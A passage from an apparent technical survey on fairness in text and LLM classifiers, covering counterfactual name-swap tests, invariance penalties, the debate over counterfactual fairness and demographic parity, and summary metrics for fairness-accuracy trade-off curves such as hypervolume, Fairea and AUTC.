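Another method is to add a description of the person to a text that makes sense without one. Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) did this in *Beyond Accuracy* with 150 MedQA questions and six LLMs. They asked each question in its original form and with six different openings, such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with", covering men and women described as White, Black or Hispanic. Of the 5,400 answers to questions with an opening, 1,097 (20.3%) differed from the model's answer to the original question.

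This figure counts changes from the model's original answer, not differences between groups. If a model gave the same new answer after all six openings, that would count as six changes, even though the model had treated the groups alike. The researchers also didn't test a harmless opening of the same length, and they ran the models at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves some randomness in the answers.

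Some of the edited questions were also contradictory. The code inserted an age of 45 unless it found an age in the opening of the question, and in one case it described a 25-year-old woman as a 45-year-old white male. The study's rates for individual models range from 16.0% to 59.3% and average 36.0%. Every model faced the same number of comparisons, so the overall rate of 20.3% must measure something different, or it would equal that average. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues describe their method as a stress test that does not isolate the effect of race or sex. It shows that the answers are unstable, but not how much of the instability is due to the demographic group.

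Even a clean name swap measures only how the classifier responds to the name, not what would have happened to the same person born into another group. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, imagine a Black defendant called Bob and ask what a White Bob would be like. He might have grown up in the same neighbourhood or a different one, and his schooling and work might also have differed. Swapping the name in Bob's file leaves his neighbourhood, schooling and work unchanged.

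### Pairs whose labels should differ

In some pairs, the correct answer depends on the group. "That's so gay" is a common insult online, unlike "That's so straight", so a good toxicity classifier should score them differently. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. They also note that replacing "black power" with "white power" may make a harmless comment toxic. In medicine, *EQUITRIAGE* excludes 22 cases from its pairs, such as pregnancies and prostate complaints, because they would make no sense for a patient of the other sex.

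Invariance limits accuracy on these pairs. If the correct label is yes for one member and no for the other, a classifier that gives both the same answer gets exactly one wrong.

Excluding asymmetric pairs takes judgement, and no simple rule finds them all. Garg and colleagues focused on the gap for harmless comments because they reasoned that asymmetric pairs are rarer among them. A harmless comment will usually stay harmless whichever group it mentions, whereas a comment that is toxic only because it attacks a particular group will become harmless under most swaps.

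### An early test on toxic comments

Garg and colleagues were also among the first to measure how much accuracy text classifiers lose when they are made invariant. They trained small neural networks on 160,000 Wikipedia comments and compared three ways of making the networks invariant, all using 35 of the identity terms.

Blindness replaces every identity term with the same placeholder, much as removing names from résumés does. Augmentation adds edited copies of the training comments and gives them the original labels. Counterfactual logit pairing adds a penalty to the training objective. The network computes a raw score g(x), called a logit, which it then converts into a probability, and the penalty is the difference between the logits of a comment and its copy:

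total loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of |g(x) − g(x′)|

Here λ sets the weight of invariance.

The researchers measured the gaps on comments from another forum that mention identity groups more often. The score gap in the table is for harmless comments of up to ten tokens. The true positive and false positive gaps are averages over all pairs of identity terms, and every figure is an average over ten training runs.

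| Method | Score gap | True positive gap | False positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmitigated | 0.140 | 0.082 | 0.084 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.114 | 0.039 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.065 |
| Pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.058 |
| Pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.104 | 0.039 |
| Pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.112 | 0.041 |

A light penalty halved the score gap and narrowed the gaps in false positive and true positive rates. The strongest penalty nearly eliminated the score gap and halved the false positive gap, but the true positive gap rose from 0.082 to 0.112, meaning the classifier detected abuse less evenly across groups.

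Among comments with identity terms, at a threshold of 0.5, the more invariant models correctly passed more harmless comments but missed more toxic ones. This trade-off hardly showed in the AUC, which stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for all methods. The researchers calculated the AUC on the Wikipedia test set, including comments that mention no identity group. The AUC also doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can stay the same when scores cross 0.5.

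To find out why, the researchers looked at toxic comments with identity terms in the test set. The model with the strongest penalty missed 83 that the unmitigated model caught, and caught 20 that the unmitigated model missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83, and none of the 20, had asymmetric counterfactuals, meaning that their toxicity depended on the group they mentioned. Asymmetric pairs explain about a third of the newly missed comments. Some of the rest may have been borderline cases that the unmitigated model caught only because an identity term raised the score.

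Applying the penalty only to harmless comments did not preserve the score differences in asymmetric ones. Among toxic comments, the score gap still fell from 0.241 to 0.029 with λ = 1. The penalized networks had learned nearly identical vectors for the different identity terms, so they could hardly distinguish the terms in any comment.

Invariance also did not carry over well to new terms. On 12 identity terms held out of training, the score gap was 0.091 for the unmitigated model, 0.090 with blindness and 0.076 with the strongest penalty.

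An invariant classifier can also be consistently wrong. With blindness, "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" both scored 0.61, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag both. With the strongest penalty, both scored 0.14.

### The least that invariance can cost

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, worked out the smallest loss that perfect invariance can cause. They measured it in log loss, which is higher when a classifier gives less probability to the correct label. In bits, log loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability, so a 50% prediction has a loss of 1 bit and a confident correct one has a loss near zero.

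Let A be the protected attribute, Y the true label, and U everything relevant about a person that A does not influence. A and U together produce the features X that the classifier uses. A person's counterfactual copy has the same U but a different A, and therefore a different X. The theorem assumes that A and U are independent and that A and X together determine U exactly.

An unconstrained classifier can use both A and U. Its lowest possible log loss is H(Y|A,U), the uncertainty about the label that remains for someone who knows both. An invariant classifier must give the same score to a person and their copy, so its score can depend only on U. Its lowest possible log loss is H(Y|U). The least possible cost is the difference:

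H(Y|U) − H(Y|A,U) = I(A;Y|U)

This conditional mutual information measures how much information the group adds about the label once U is known. If it is zero, a classifier can be perfectly invariant without losing accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues also proved that an invariant classifier can achieve this minimum by averaging the best unconstrained predictions for the person and the copy, weighting each by its group's share of the population.

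Suppose the two groups are equally large and that, among people with the same U, 60% of one group and 40% of the other are positive. The best unconstrained classifier predicts 0.6 for the first group and 0.4 for the second, which gives a log loss of 0.971 bits. It classifies everyone in the first group as positive and everyone in the second as negative, and is right 60% of the time. The best invariant classifier predicts 0.5 for everyone. Its log loss is only 0.029 bits higher, at 1 bit, but its accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing.

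With rates of 90% and 70%, the invariant prediction is 0.8 for everyone. Log loss rises by more, 0.047 bits, but accuracy doesn't fall, because both classifiers label everyone positive and so are 80% accurate. The theorem therefore gives a minimum for how much the probabilities worsen, and a developer who cares about accuracy has to measure that separately.

For text, a developer can approximate the method by running a comment and its edited copy through the classifier and averaging the scores. The averaged score is invariant by construction, but it is the best possible only if the original predictions were the best possible. The toxicity classifier's scores of 0.98 and 0.02 would average to 0.50 for both sentences, putting two harmless comments at the threshold.

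The method also needs accurate copies. In simulations with known counterfactuals, averaging had the lowest error of the perfectly invariant methods that Zhou and colleagues tested. When they added noise to the copies, invariance and accuracy both tended to get worse.

### How invariance relates to parity

Parity and counterfactual invariance do not guarantee each other. GPT-5.4-mini is close to parity on the paired résumés but flips on 7.4% of them. A toxicity classifier that ignored identity terms would be invariant to swapping them, but it could still have a parity gap. If 30% of comments about group A and 10% of comments about group B were toxic because of words other than the identity terms, an accurate classifier of this kind would have a gap of about 20 points.

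Theorists have nevertheless disputed whether the two are equivalent. The dispute concerns counterfactual fairness, a form of invariance that Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) defined with a causal model in *Counterfactual Fairness*. The model specifies how a protected attribute influences a person's other features, and the prediction must stay the same when the attribute changes and those features change with it.

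*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) argues that the two criteria are equivalent, with a proof for each direction. The first proof shows that a counterfactually fair classifier satisfies parity if the background factors behind its predictions are independent of the protected attribute. This result is largely uncontested, and *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves a similar one for university admissions when no hidden factor influences both the applicant's sex and the other variables. The second proof defines the background factor as the classifier's own output and concludes that any classifier satisfying parity is counterfactually fair with respect to that factor.

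In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), Ricardo Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 definition, rejects the second proof with a counterexample. Suppose test scores follow a bell curve in each of two groups, with different averages and spreads. A rule rates each person by how many standard deviations they are above or below their own group's average. The ratings have the same distribution in both groups, so any cut-off satisfies demographic parity. But counterfactual fairness requires that each person's rating would be the same if they had belonged to the other group. Whether it would be depends on how a person's score in one group correlates with the score they would have had in the other, and nobody can observe both.

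Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness when the causal model is fixed in advance. Their result relies on choosing a causal model to suit the classifier. If the causal model is supposed to describe how the world works, it can't be chosen this way, and Silva's objection holds.

Which kind of parity follows from invariance depends on how the data came about. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two causal directions. When the label shapes the text, as when a reviewer writes a review to explain a star rating they have in mind, an invariant classifier satisfies equalized odds. When the text shapes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, the result depends on why the group and the label are linked. If they share a hidden common cause, invariance implies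 demographic parity. If the link comes from how the examples were selected, and the group carries no real information about the label, invariance implies equalized odds.

By this reasoning, invariance in Bias in Bios should imply equalized odds, because people's occupations shape their biographies. In toxicity detection, the text shapes the label, because annotators read a comment before they rate it. Invariance might then imply demographic parity, but the theorem requires the parts of the text that the group does not influence to be statistically independent of the group. Comments about some groups may be more hostile in those parts, in which case parity need not follow.

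Counterfactual invariance implies the matching parity measure, but the reverse does not hold, so enforcing the measure does not guarantee invariance. To see whether it helps in practice, Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on Amazon reviews with a penalty for violating either equalized odds or demographic parity. In one test, they altered common words to carry a spurious signal about the rating. The label shaped the text, so equalized odds was the matching measure. Penalizing its violation reduced the flip rate to 1.4%. The demographic parity penalty reduced it to 2.8% at best, and strong versions of that penalty greatly reduced accuracy. On other reviews where the label shaped the text, the demographic parity penalty made predictions more sensitive to edits than no penalty at all.

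They also tested whether invariance helps when the data change. They trained models on reviews in which positive or negative sentiment was linked to the label, then varied the strength and direction of that link in the test data. Models with the matching penalty were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set, because they no longer relied on the link, but more accurate when the link changed. In one of the tests, the model without a penalty did worse than chance when the link was reversed.

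Anthis and Veitch extended the theory to biased data. They assume that changing the group would not change the label, so the two are associated only because of how the data arose. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to demographic parity if the labels contain errors that depend on the group, to equalized odds if the label affects who enters the dataset, and to calibration if the features affect who enters. Calibration means that people who receive the same prediction are equally likely to be positive whatever their group.

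One test used the Adult data with a simulated protected attribute and corrupted the labels of one group. The counterfactually fair classifier was less accurate than an ordinary one on the corrupted labels (77.0% vs. 82.8%) but more accurate on the original labels (82.0% vs. 80.3%). The experiment with students' exam results showed the same pattern. When the simulated bias came from the features that determined who entered the dataset, the two classifiers were almost equally accurate on both versions of the data.

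Real data may not fit these causal models. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities. They made pairs of original and edited images by changing sex-related features such as beards and jawlines, and human annotators removed the poor edits, leaving 230 of 720. Penalizing the classifiers for treating the original and edited images differently cut the flip rate from 10.3% to 2.5%. Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 94.1%, and the equalized odds gap widened from 47.1 to 51.0 points.

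This is probably because the penalized classifier relied more on other features associated with sex, such as hair length. Edits to hair length alone flipped 15.3% of the unmitigated classifier's predictions and 20.4% of the penalized one's. A text classifier could respond similarly if a penalty stopped it from using identity terms but not the words that often appear with them.

Jung and colleagues proved that an invariant classifier can have a large equalized odds gap only if it is sensitive to such associated features. They therefore took the unmitigated classifier's internal vectors, which depended less on hair length, averaged them over the two images in each pair, and trained a new classifier to match that average for both images. The equalized odds gap fell to 13.2 points with a flip rate of 4.4%, but accuracy dropped further, to 93.1%.

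## Trade-off curves and the numbers that summarize them

The trade-off parameter λ is the weight of a penalty in some debiasing methods. In others it is the largest gap that training allows, or the number of rounds in which the method removes group information from the model's vectors. Each value of λ produces a classifier with its own accuracy and gap, so a single result is a poor basis for judging a method. Researchers instead run the method at many values of λ and plot the results as a curve. To compare several methods, they often reduce each curve to one number, and which method ranks best can depend on the number they choose.

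### Drawing the curve

The developer splits the labelled data into training data, validation data for choosing among classifiers, and test data for the final figures. The developer then trains or adjusts one classifier for each value of λ. Xian and colleagues, for example, ran one method at 16 settings. For Civil Comments, they used 20,000 comments for training, 20,000 for validation and 50,000 for testing.

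The developer then measures every classifier on the validation data and discards any that is dominated, meaning that another classifier beats it on accuracy or the gap and does at least as well on the other. The remaining classifiers form the method's Pareto frontier. This frontier shows what one method achieved with a particular model, dataset and amount of tuning, so it only estimates the true frontier, which *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) defines over all possible classifiers.

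Finally, the developer measures the remaining classifiers on the test data and plots the results. Choosing the frontier on the test data itself would make the curve look too good, because some classifiers do well there by luck. If ten classifiers are all truly 88% accurate and make unrelated errors, the best of them will typically appear to be about 89% accurate on 2,000 test comments. Xian and colleagues choose the frontier on validation data for this reason, but when they compute their summary score, they drop any point that another dominates on the test data, which again slightly favors lucky classifiers.

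Researchers usually join neighbouring points with straight lines. A developer can achieve any point on these lines by randomly splitting the comments between the two classifiers. With an even split, the accuracy and each group's share of flagged comments will, on average, be halfway between those of the two classifiers. If random decisions are unacceptable, the curve is a staircase, and the best choice for any maximum gap is the most accurate classifier within that limit.

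One end of the curve should be the unmitigated classifier. In *fairlib* (2022), a software library for comparing debiasing methods on text, setting λ to zero gives the model without debiasing. But varying λ doesn't always produce a consistent curve. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of methods that act during training, found that the results of adversarial debiasing (the two-network method from Zhao and Gordon's experiment on Adult) were scattered across the plot.

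### The baseline that any method should beat

A classifier that labels every comment harmless treats all groups alike. Its demographic parity gap, equalized odds gap and flip rate are all zero, and in the toxicity example it is 80% accurate. A developer can therefore narrow the gap with no skill at all, by replacing a random share r of the unmitigated classifier's predictions with "harmless", the majority class:

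accuracy = (1 − r) × 89.75% + r × 80%

parity gap = (1 − r) × 19.5 points

Replacing 48.7% of the predictions reduces the gap to 10 points, at an accuracy of 85.0%. A debiasing method that reaches the same gap with 84% accuracy is worse than this baseline, which discards almost half the predictions without looking at them. In this example, the baseline's accuracy is 80% plus half the gap.

Hort, Zhang and colleagues built Fairea, a procedure for testing debiasing methods, around this baseline (ESEC/FSE 2021). Xian and colleagues use the same line as their "no mitigation" baseline.

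Beating the baseline is a modest achievement. If moderators know which group each comment mentions, they can withdraw 95 of the 310 flags in group A at random, again without reading the comments. The gap falls to 10 points and accuracy is still 87.1%, more than two points above the baseline.

Random replacement also fails as a baseline for some measures of fairness. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that it could widen the gap in error rates between groups. The toxicity example shows why. The unmitigated classifier's error rates are 13% for group A and 7.5% for group B, a gap of 5.5 points. A classifier that calls everything harmless misclassifies 30% of group A's comments and 10% of group B's, a gap of 20 points.

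### Two methods whose curves cross

Suppose a developer debiases the toxicity classifier with two methods, P and Q, and each method gives two operating points on the test data.

| Operating point | Parity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| P, strong setting | 0.02 | 0.860 |
| P, mild setting | 0.10 | 0.885 |
| Q, strong setting | 0.05 | 0.880 |
| Q, mild setting | 0.15 | 0.890 |
| Unmitigated | 0.195 | 0.8975 |

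None of these points dominates another, and all four debiased classifiers beat random replacement. Which method is better depends on the largest gap the developer will accept:

| Largest gap allowed | Best accuracy with P | Best accuracy with Q | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.860 | none available | P |
| 0.05 | 0.860 | 0.880 | Q |
| 0.10 | 0.885 | 0.880 | P |
| 0.15 | 0.885 | 0.890 | Q |

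The leading method changes at every step, partly because each method has only two points. If the developer can randomly mix Q's two classifiers, Q also reaches 0.885 at a gap of 0.10, matching P.

*Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) reports crossing curves from a comparison of four debiasing methods on biographies from Bias in Bios. The biographies were split into four groups by gender and by whether the person came from a wealthy country. INLP repeatedly removes from the text's vectors the directions that reveal the group. The other three methods, ADV, DADV and A-ADV, are versions of adversarial debiasing. A-ADV did best over most of the range, but its curve crossed others, so the paper could call it better only within particular ranges.

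A developer who knows the largest acceptable gap can pick the most accurate validated classifier within that limit, even if the curves cross. *fairlib* recommends this kind of comparison, fixing one measure and finding the best value of the other. Researchers who publish a general-purpose method don't know their readers' limits, so they look for a number that summarizes the whole curve.

### Numbers for a single point

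The simplest summary is the accuracy lost for each point of gap closed:

(accuracy before − accuracy after) / (gap before − gap after)

Q's strong setting loses 1.75 points of accuracy while reducing the gap by 14.5 points, or 0.12 points of accuracy per point of gap closed. The same ratio is 0.21 for P's strong setting and 0.50 for random replacement.

The ratio is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how much the method reduced the gap. P's strong setting has the worst ratio of the four, partly because it leaves the smallest gap, and removing the last points of the gap usually lowers accuracy the most, as it did in Zhao and Gordon's experiment. A method can therefore get a good ratio by removing only part of the gap. The ratio also becomes unstable when the gap barely changes, because the denominator is then close to zero.

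Distance to the ideal point takes both measures into account directly. If the ideal is perfect accuracy with no gap, the distance is

√((1 − accuracy)² + gap²)

The distance is √(0.12² + 0.05²) = 0.130 for Q's strong setting and √(0.14² + 0.02²) = 0.141 for P's. The two mild settings are further away, so Q is better by this measure. As Han and colleagues note, a classifier that dominates another always has the smaller distance, so the closest point must lie on the frontier.

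The result depends on where the ideal lies. Nobody expects debiasing to raise accuracy to 100%, so a developer might instead set the ideal's accuracy to that of the unmitigated classifier, 0.8975. P's strong setting is then closer to the ideal, at a distance of 0.043 compared with 0.053 for Q's. Han and colleagues prove more generally that when two classifiers are equally far from the ideal, raising the ideal's accuracy makes the more accurate classifier the closer one.

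The distance also depends on the scale of the fairness measure. Xian and colleagues trained classifiers on LLM outputs or vectors, and the most accurate had an equalized odds gap of 0.49 on Bias in Bios but a weighted false positive gap of only 0.007 on Civil Comments. A gap that small barely changes the distance, so without rescaling, a ranking on Civil Comments would follow accuracy alone. Han and colleagues recommend putting accuracy and fairness on a common scale before computing the distance.

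A distance also describes one classifier, so the researcher has to choose a value of λ for each method before comparing them. Han and colleagues tried seven rules for making this choice on validation data, then measured the distance to the ideal on test data. The method with the smallest test distance depended on the rule. It was INLP when they took each method's most accurate classifier, DADV when they took the fairest, ADV when they took the fairest whose accuracy was within 10 points of the unmitigated classifier's, and A-ADV when they took the one with the smallest validation distance.

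Choosing the fairest classifier also led to a degenerate solution, in which INLP scored 100% on fairness but only 29.8% on accuracy. A classifier could be about as accurate by labeling everyone a professor, since professors made up 30% of the training data.

### Hypervolume

Researchers can avoid choosing a single λ by measuring an area. Hypervolume, a standard measure in engineering problems with several goals, is the size of the region that a method's points dominate, up to a chosen reference point that represents a bad result. For two points with gaps g₁ < g₂ and accuracies a₁ < a₂, and a reference point with gap G and accuracy A, it is

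(g₂ − g₁)(a₁ − A) + (G − g₂)(a₂ − A)

*Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) gives the main argument for using hypervolume. A method whose frontier dominates another's always has the larger hypervolume. A large value can also mean that the method offers a wide range of trade-offs.

When curves cross, the choice of reference point can determine which one scores higher. In the toxicity example, a natural choice is the unmitigated classifier's gap, 0.195, and the majority-class accuracy, 0.80. P then scores 0.08 × 0.06 + 0.095 × 0.085 = 0.0129 and Q scores 0.0121. If the reference gap is instead 1, the largest possible, P scores 0.0813 and Q scores 0.0845. Q now scores higher because its best accuracy is half a point above P's, and the larger reference gap makes that advantage count over a much wider range of gaps, including gaps far above the unmitigated classifier's.

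Papers choose the reference point differently. *FairRF* (2026) takes the worst value of each measure that any method produced and adds 0.5. For P and Q, this puts the reference point at a gap of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.36, and P has the larger hypervolume, 0.329 to 0.317. *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy* (2025) criticizes hypervolume for treating both goals equally even when fairness is harder to improve, and moves the reference point to give fairness more weight. Both choices are defensible, but hypervolumes from papers with different reference points are not comparable.

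### Fairea's regions and its area score

Fairea compares each debiased classifier with the unmitigated classifier and the random-replacement baseline. These two reference points divide the plot into five regions, shown here with the figures from the toxicity example.

| Region | Accuracy | Gap | Example (accuracy, gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | Narrows | 90.5%, 15 points |
| Good trade-off | Falls, but stays above the baseline | Narrows | 88%, 10 points |
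| Poor trade-off | Falls below the baseline | Narrows | 84%, 10 points |
| Inverted trade-off | Rises | Widens | 91%, 22 points |
| Lose-lose | Falls | Widens | 88%, 22 points |

A classifier in the good region also gets an area score, which is the area enclosed by the baseline and the vertical and horizontal lines drawn to it from the classifier's operating point. Q's strong setting has an accuracy of 0.88 at a gap of 0.05. The baseline's accuracy at that gap is 0.825, so the vertical line is 0.055 long. The baseline reaches an accuracy of 0.88 at a gap of 0.16, so the horizontal line is 0.11 long. The area is half the product of these lengths, or 0.0030. Q's strong setting ranks first, since P's strong setting scores 0.0025 and the two mild settings score less.

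The score has three weaknesses. It describes a single point, so it depends on the choice of λ. It also depends on the baseline's steepness, so scores from different datasets are hard to compare. Classifiers in the win-win region get no area, because Chen and colleagues rank all of them above every good trade-off. A classifier that gained a hundredth of a point on both measures would therefore outrank Q's strong setting, which closes almost three-quarters of the gap.

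Chen and colleagues ran the largest early study to use Fairea. They applied 17 debiasing methods to eight tasks, including predicting income on Adult and rearrest on COMPAS, with three conventional types of classifier and four small neural networks. They repeated each run 50 times and scored it on 15 combinations of an accuracy measure and a fairness measure. In 25% of cases, debiasing reduced both performance and fairness.

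The best method in the study depended on whether results were compared by region or by area. Reweighting, which gives training examples weights that balance groups and labels, was best by region, with a win-win or good trade-off in 77% of cases. Fairway, which removes ambiguous training examples and then searches for model settings that do well on both goals, was best by area. It came first in 30% of scenarios (combinations of task, model and pair of measures), compared with only 13% for reweighting. A method that is reliably decent can do well in the count of regions without often being the best.

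No method came first in more than 30% of scenarios overall, and the leader changed with the task. Optimized pre-processing, which alters the training data, came first in 77% of scenarios on COMPAS with sex as the protected attribute, but in none on Adult. The results also depended on the fairness measure. The researchers tuned a post-processing method called reject option classification to narrow the demographic parity gap. When they measured parity and accuracy, it landed in the lose-lose region in 1.3% of cases. When they scored the same classifiers on the average of the true positive and false positive rate gaps, it landed there in 22.6%. None of the models was an LLM, so the study is better evidence about how to compare methods than about which one to choose for an LLM classifier.

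Later methods beat the baseline so often that it hardly distinguished them from one another. In *FITNESS* (2023), the method of the same name beat the baseline in 96.7% of cases, and its closest rival did in 91.3%.

### The area under the trade-off curve

Han and colleagues proposed measuring the area under the whole curve, which requires no choice of λ. On the biographies, DADV came first with 44.5, just ahead of A-ADV with 44.0. They also suggested measuring only the part of the curve where accuracy or fairness is acceptable.

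Xian and colleagues use a related score, the area under the trade-off curve (AUTC). It counts only accuracy above that of the majority-class classifier, because that classifier achieves its accuracy with no gap. To build the curve, they keep the Pareto-optimal points, add the majority-class classifier at a gap of zero, and join neighbouring points with straight lines. The curve stays flat at the method's highest accuracy to the right of the last point.

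The flat stretch causes a problem, because a method with high accuracy keeps accumulating area at large gaps even if it does badly at small ones. In their appendix, Xian and colleagues correct for this with a cut-off v and a penalty γ:

AUTC = ∫₀ᵛ (v − u)^γ · max(0, T(u) − b) du / ∫₀ᵛ (v − u)^γ · (1 − b) du

Here u is a gap, T(u) is the curve's accuracy at that gap, and b is the accuracy of the majority-class classifier. Gaps above v have no weight. With γ = 0, all gaps up to v have equal weight. With γ = 1, the value Xian and colleagues use, the weight falls linearly from its maximum at a gap of zero to nothing at v. The denominator is the area a perfect classifier would have, so the score runs from 0 to 1.

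With b = 0.80 and v set to the unmitigated classifier's gap of 0.195, P scores 0.371 and Q scores 0.373 when γ = 0. When γ = 1, P scores 0.332 and Q scores 0.319. The correction reverses the ranking because P is much more accurate at the smallest gaps, where the weights are highest. The cut-off can also reverse the ranking. With γ = 0, P leads for any cut-off below 0.18 and Q leads above it.

Where the curves end can also change which method leads. If both end at the unmitigated classifier, P leads even with γ = 0, by 0.386 to 0.377. Adding that point also shows that Q's mild setting is a poor choice, because randomly mixing Q's strong setting with the unmitigated classifier would give the same gap of 0.15 with an accuracy of 0.892 instead of 0.890.

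An AUTC of 0.33 is better than it looks because the base rates differ, which lowers the highest possible score. Zhao and Gordon's bound limits accuracy in this example to 0.90 plus half the gap, so with γ = 1 no classifier can score above 0.66. The random-replacement baseline scores 0.16. Reporting both values next to a method's score would show how much of the possible improvement the method achieved.

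*Learning Fair Classifiers via Min-Max F-divergence Regularization* (2023) had already limited the area to relevant gaps. It counts only gaps up to that of the unconstrained classifier, since a developer can have that gap without any debiasing. Xian and colleagues set the cut-off v at the gap of the most accurate classifier among those they trained on LLM outputs or vectors. For demographic parity, their cut-offs ranged from 0.09 on Bias in Bios to 0.305 on ACSIncome. Because v depends on which methods are compared, adding a slightly more accurate classifier with a larger gap can change every other method's score.

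The table collects the results for P and Q. For summaries of a single point, it shows each method's best value.

| Summary | P | Q | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost per point of gap closed | 0.13 | 0.12 | Q |
| Distance to the ideal, ideal accuracy 1 | 0.141 | 0.130 | Q |
| Distance to the ideal, ideal accuracy 0.8975 | 0.043 | 0.053 | P |
| Hypervolume, reference gap 0.195 | 0.0129 | 0.0121 | P |
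| Hypervolume, reference gap 1 | 0.0813 | 0.0845 | Q |
| Fairea area score | 0.0025 | 0.0030 | Q |
| AUTC, γ = 0 | 0.371 | 0.373 | Q |
| AUTC, γ = 1 | 0.332 | 0.319 | P |

Many of these differences are small enough that they could be due to chance in a real experiment. But the summaries would disagree even with exact figures, because each weights small and large gaps differently. Choosing the summary and its settings before seeing the results at least prevents researchers from picking the one that favours their own method.

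### Flip rate on the fairness axis

The same procedure works for counterfactual invariance. The developer varies the strength of the invariance penalty and plots accuracy against the flip rate. The two measures may come from different data.

Kher and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models*, compare methods this way, measuring fairness by how much predictions change when a causal model alters the protected attribute. Ideally, they argue, the better method would be fairer at every level of performance. Because this may be too strict, they require it only to be fairer on average, which amounts to comparing areas. Their models predict quantities instead of classes, and they fit a straight line through each method's results before comparing them. The line smooths out noise, but it can also hide bends that show a method is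 good at one end of the range and poor at the other.

Replacing predictions at random can raise the flip rate. Suppose the classifier in the toxicity example flips on 6% of pairs and flags both comments in another 18%. If a program replaces half of all predictions with "harmless", choosing at random for each comment separately, it removes half of the original flips, which leaves 3%. But it also replaces exactly one prediction in half of the pairs with two flags, which creates new flips in 9% of pairs and doubles the flip rate to 12%.

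The baseline is usable only if the program treats both comments in a pair alike. Replacing half of the pairs then reduces the flip rate from 6% to 3% and accuracy to 84.9%. Likewise, a random mixture of two classifiers has the flip rate shown on the straight line between them only if both comments in a pair always go to the same classifier.

This curve also has a different target, which is the flip rate under harmless rewording rather than zero. The plot should mark that rate. A drop below it may only mean that the classifier has become less sensitive to wording in general.

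### Plotting accuracy, parity and invariance together

Narrowing one gap can widen another or raise the flip rate, and a two-axis plot can't show this. The classifiers Jung and colleagues trained to recognize blond hair are an example.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Equalized odds gap (points) | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmitigated | 95.5% | 47.1 | 10.3% |
| Penalty on differences within pairs | 94.1% | 51.0 | 2.5% |
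| Averaged vectors | 93.1% | 13.2 | 4.4% |

When the classifiers are compared on accuracy, the equalized odds gap and the flip rate together, none dominates another, because each is the best on one measure. On a plot of only accuracy against the equalized odds gap, the unmitigated classifier dominates the penalized one, so the penalty looks like a failure. On a plot of only accuracy against the flip rate, the penalized classifier dominates the one with averaged vectors.

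A developer can plot accuracy against the gap and colour each point by its flip rate. *Pareto-Guided Teacher Alignment for Fair Personalized Text Generation* (2026) takes a similar approach to generated text. It uses matched pairs that differ only in demographic attributes and reports several measures of disparity along with how well the text suits its reader. It treats these measures as trade-offs instead of looking for a single best score.

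A third measure makes the frontier less selective, so being on it is weaker evidence of quality. Among 20 classifiers whose scores on the measures are unrelated, an average of 3.6 are on the frontier with two measures and 7.3 with three. The developer therefore needs another way to choose, and the simplest is to set limits on two measures and maximize the third. In Jung and colleagues' results, a limit of 5% on the flip rate rules out the unmitigated classifier, and a limit of 20 points on the equalized odds gap leaves only the one with averaged vectors, which loses 2.4 points of accuracy.

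## Debiasing through the prompt

The easiest way to debias an LLM classifier is to change the text it receives. Developers can instruct the model to be fair or to ignore a particular attribute. They can add worked examples to the prompt and choose who appears in them and with which labels. They can also delete names, pronouns and other signs of the group before the model reads the text. Developers can use all of these methods with closed commercial models.

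An instruction leaves the group information in the input and relies on the model to ignore it or compensate for it. Deleting the group information doesn't depend on the model following an instruction, but it can also remove useful information.

### Why an instruction can't aim at parity

The demographic parity gap is a property of a whole set of decisions. A model that classifies one comment per request has no record of how many comments about each group it has already flagged, so it can't determine whether another flag would widen or narrow the gap.

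If a developer tells the toxicity classifier to flag comments about both groups at the same rate, the model can flag comments about group A less readily or those about group B more readily. This resembles setting a separate threshold for each group, which is the best correction when the group is known. But the shift needed to close a 19.5-point gap depends on all the other comments, which the model doesn't have access to. It may shift too little, or so far that the gap reopens in the other direction. Equalized odds is even harder to achieve because it also depends on the true labels.

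Counterfactual invariance suits an instruction better, because "Decide as if you didn't know this person's sex" describes what to do with a single input, and a model that followed it perfectly would be invariant. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can do this. They wrote 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, in eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four races. A ninth version mentioned neither gender nor race, to show what the model decides without that information.

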